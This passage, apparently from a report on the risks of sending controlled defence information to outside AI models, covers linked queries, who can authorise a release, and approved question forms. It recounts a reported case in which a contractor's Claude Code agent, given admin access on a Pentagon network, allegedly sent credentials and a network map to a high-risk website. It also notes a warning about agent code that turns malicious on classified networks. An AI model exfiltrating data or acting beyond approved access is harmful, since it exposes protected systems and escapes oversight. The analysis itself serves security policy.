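Even if none of 30 prompts contains controlled information, they may reveal a plan when read together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak against an observer who links many queries, and PAPILLON and Privacy-R1 handle only one question at a time.

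A provider that keeps logs makes this linking easier, because it may store the account, time and network address with each prompt. An observer could be a curious employee or someone who steals the logs years later.

The subject of a question can be sensitive even if its wording isn't. If 40 engineers at one shipyard ask textbook questions about quieter pump mountings in the same month, someone reading the logs could infer that the yard has a noise problem.

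### When not to ask, and who decides

Some questions should not go to an outside model because asking them reveals a secret interest. An analyst who asks how to jam a particular foreign radar has revealed the target, however the prompt is phrased. Other questions should stay inside because removing the controlled information also removes the fact that determines the answer. If the officer had suspected that burst seals were causing the pumps to fail, a general formula for spares would have answered the wrong question. It is also better not to ask an outside model a question if nobody inside can check its reply.

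Any user can decide not to query an outside model, but neither a user nor a filter has the authority to decide that controlled information is harmless enough to send. For classified information, an official with the power to declassify it must decide. For controlled unclassified information (CUI), the agency that designated it, or someone that agency has authorised, must decide. Export-controlled data needs a licence or a valid exemption if a foreign person may receive it. Defence contracts also commonly require a contractor to get the contracting officer's written approval before releasing unclassified information about the work.

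Nobody could review every prompt this way. A security office could instead approve certain forms of question in advance, such as the spares prompt with its letters left in place, and require review for anything else. It would also need to check the approved forms together, because two forms that are harmless on their own may be revealing when combined.

### A personal agent on a Pentagon network

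All four ways of asking rely on a person or a local program to control what information is sent outside. An agent that runs on an outside model can remove that control, because it reads files and contacts other systems as it works.

WIRED reported such a case on 29 October 2026, citing unnamed sources. *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. It says that a contractor employed by Accenture, a consulting company, connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a system on NIPRNet. The system held CUI, and several intelligence agencies used it. The contractor reportedly gave the agent login credentials with administrative access so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The agent appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that a US standards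 agency had flagged as high risk.

The agent ran for about two months before someone identified it and fixed the vulnerability, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026).

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

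IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) notes that Accenture did not name the investigators or make clear whether it denies that the connection and the transfer happened. There is no public evidence that anyone used the website's weakness to steal the data, and WIRED found no indication that hackers had reached a classified system. WIRED's sources said Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours and initially did not, but nobody has publicly established that the reporting rule applied.

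The connection would have been a problem even without the outside website that the accounts concentrate on. Claude Code normally sends the text it works on to a model on outside servers. If the agent read files containing CUI, it presumably sent their contents there too, through a personal account that the department had not approved.

The code the agent wrote is also a concern because, according to The Vanguard USA, the military often tests tools on NIPRNet, an unclassified network, before moving them to classified ones. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then do something malicious on a secret network. The reports contain no evidence that this happened here.

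### How common is unapproved use?

No armed force appears to have published a count of staff who use unapproved AI tools, but surveys of office workers suggest that the practice is widespread. In the 2024 Work Trend Index by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 per cent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The figure cannot be applied to people who handle controlled information, because a worker's own tool is not necessarily forbidden and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells an approved alternative.

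Incident reports would undercount leaks of controlled information to outside models. Matt Triner, who runs a Washington IT consultancy, told WIRED that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. An employee who has pasted a restricted page into a chatbot has a similar reason not to report it.

There is no good public evidence on whether bans work. Defense Department staff were barred from using Claude when WIRED published its story, but the incident was reported only as happening earlier in the year, so it is unclear whether the ban was in force when the incident happened. Blocking AI websites can stop traffic from managed computers, but someone can still retype a question on a personal phone, where the employer has no log of what was sent.

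Approved AI tools probably reduce unapproved use, since people who have a good tool have less reason to use a forbidden one. But the heavy use of GenAI.mil shows only that staff want such tools. To show that the portal reduced unapproved use, the department would have to compare traffic to outside AI services before and after it opened, and allow for use on personal devices.

An alternative also has to do the same job. The Accenture contractor reportedly wanted an agent that could write code and set up servers, so a chatbot without those functions would not have replaced it.
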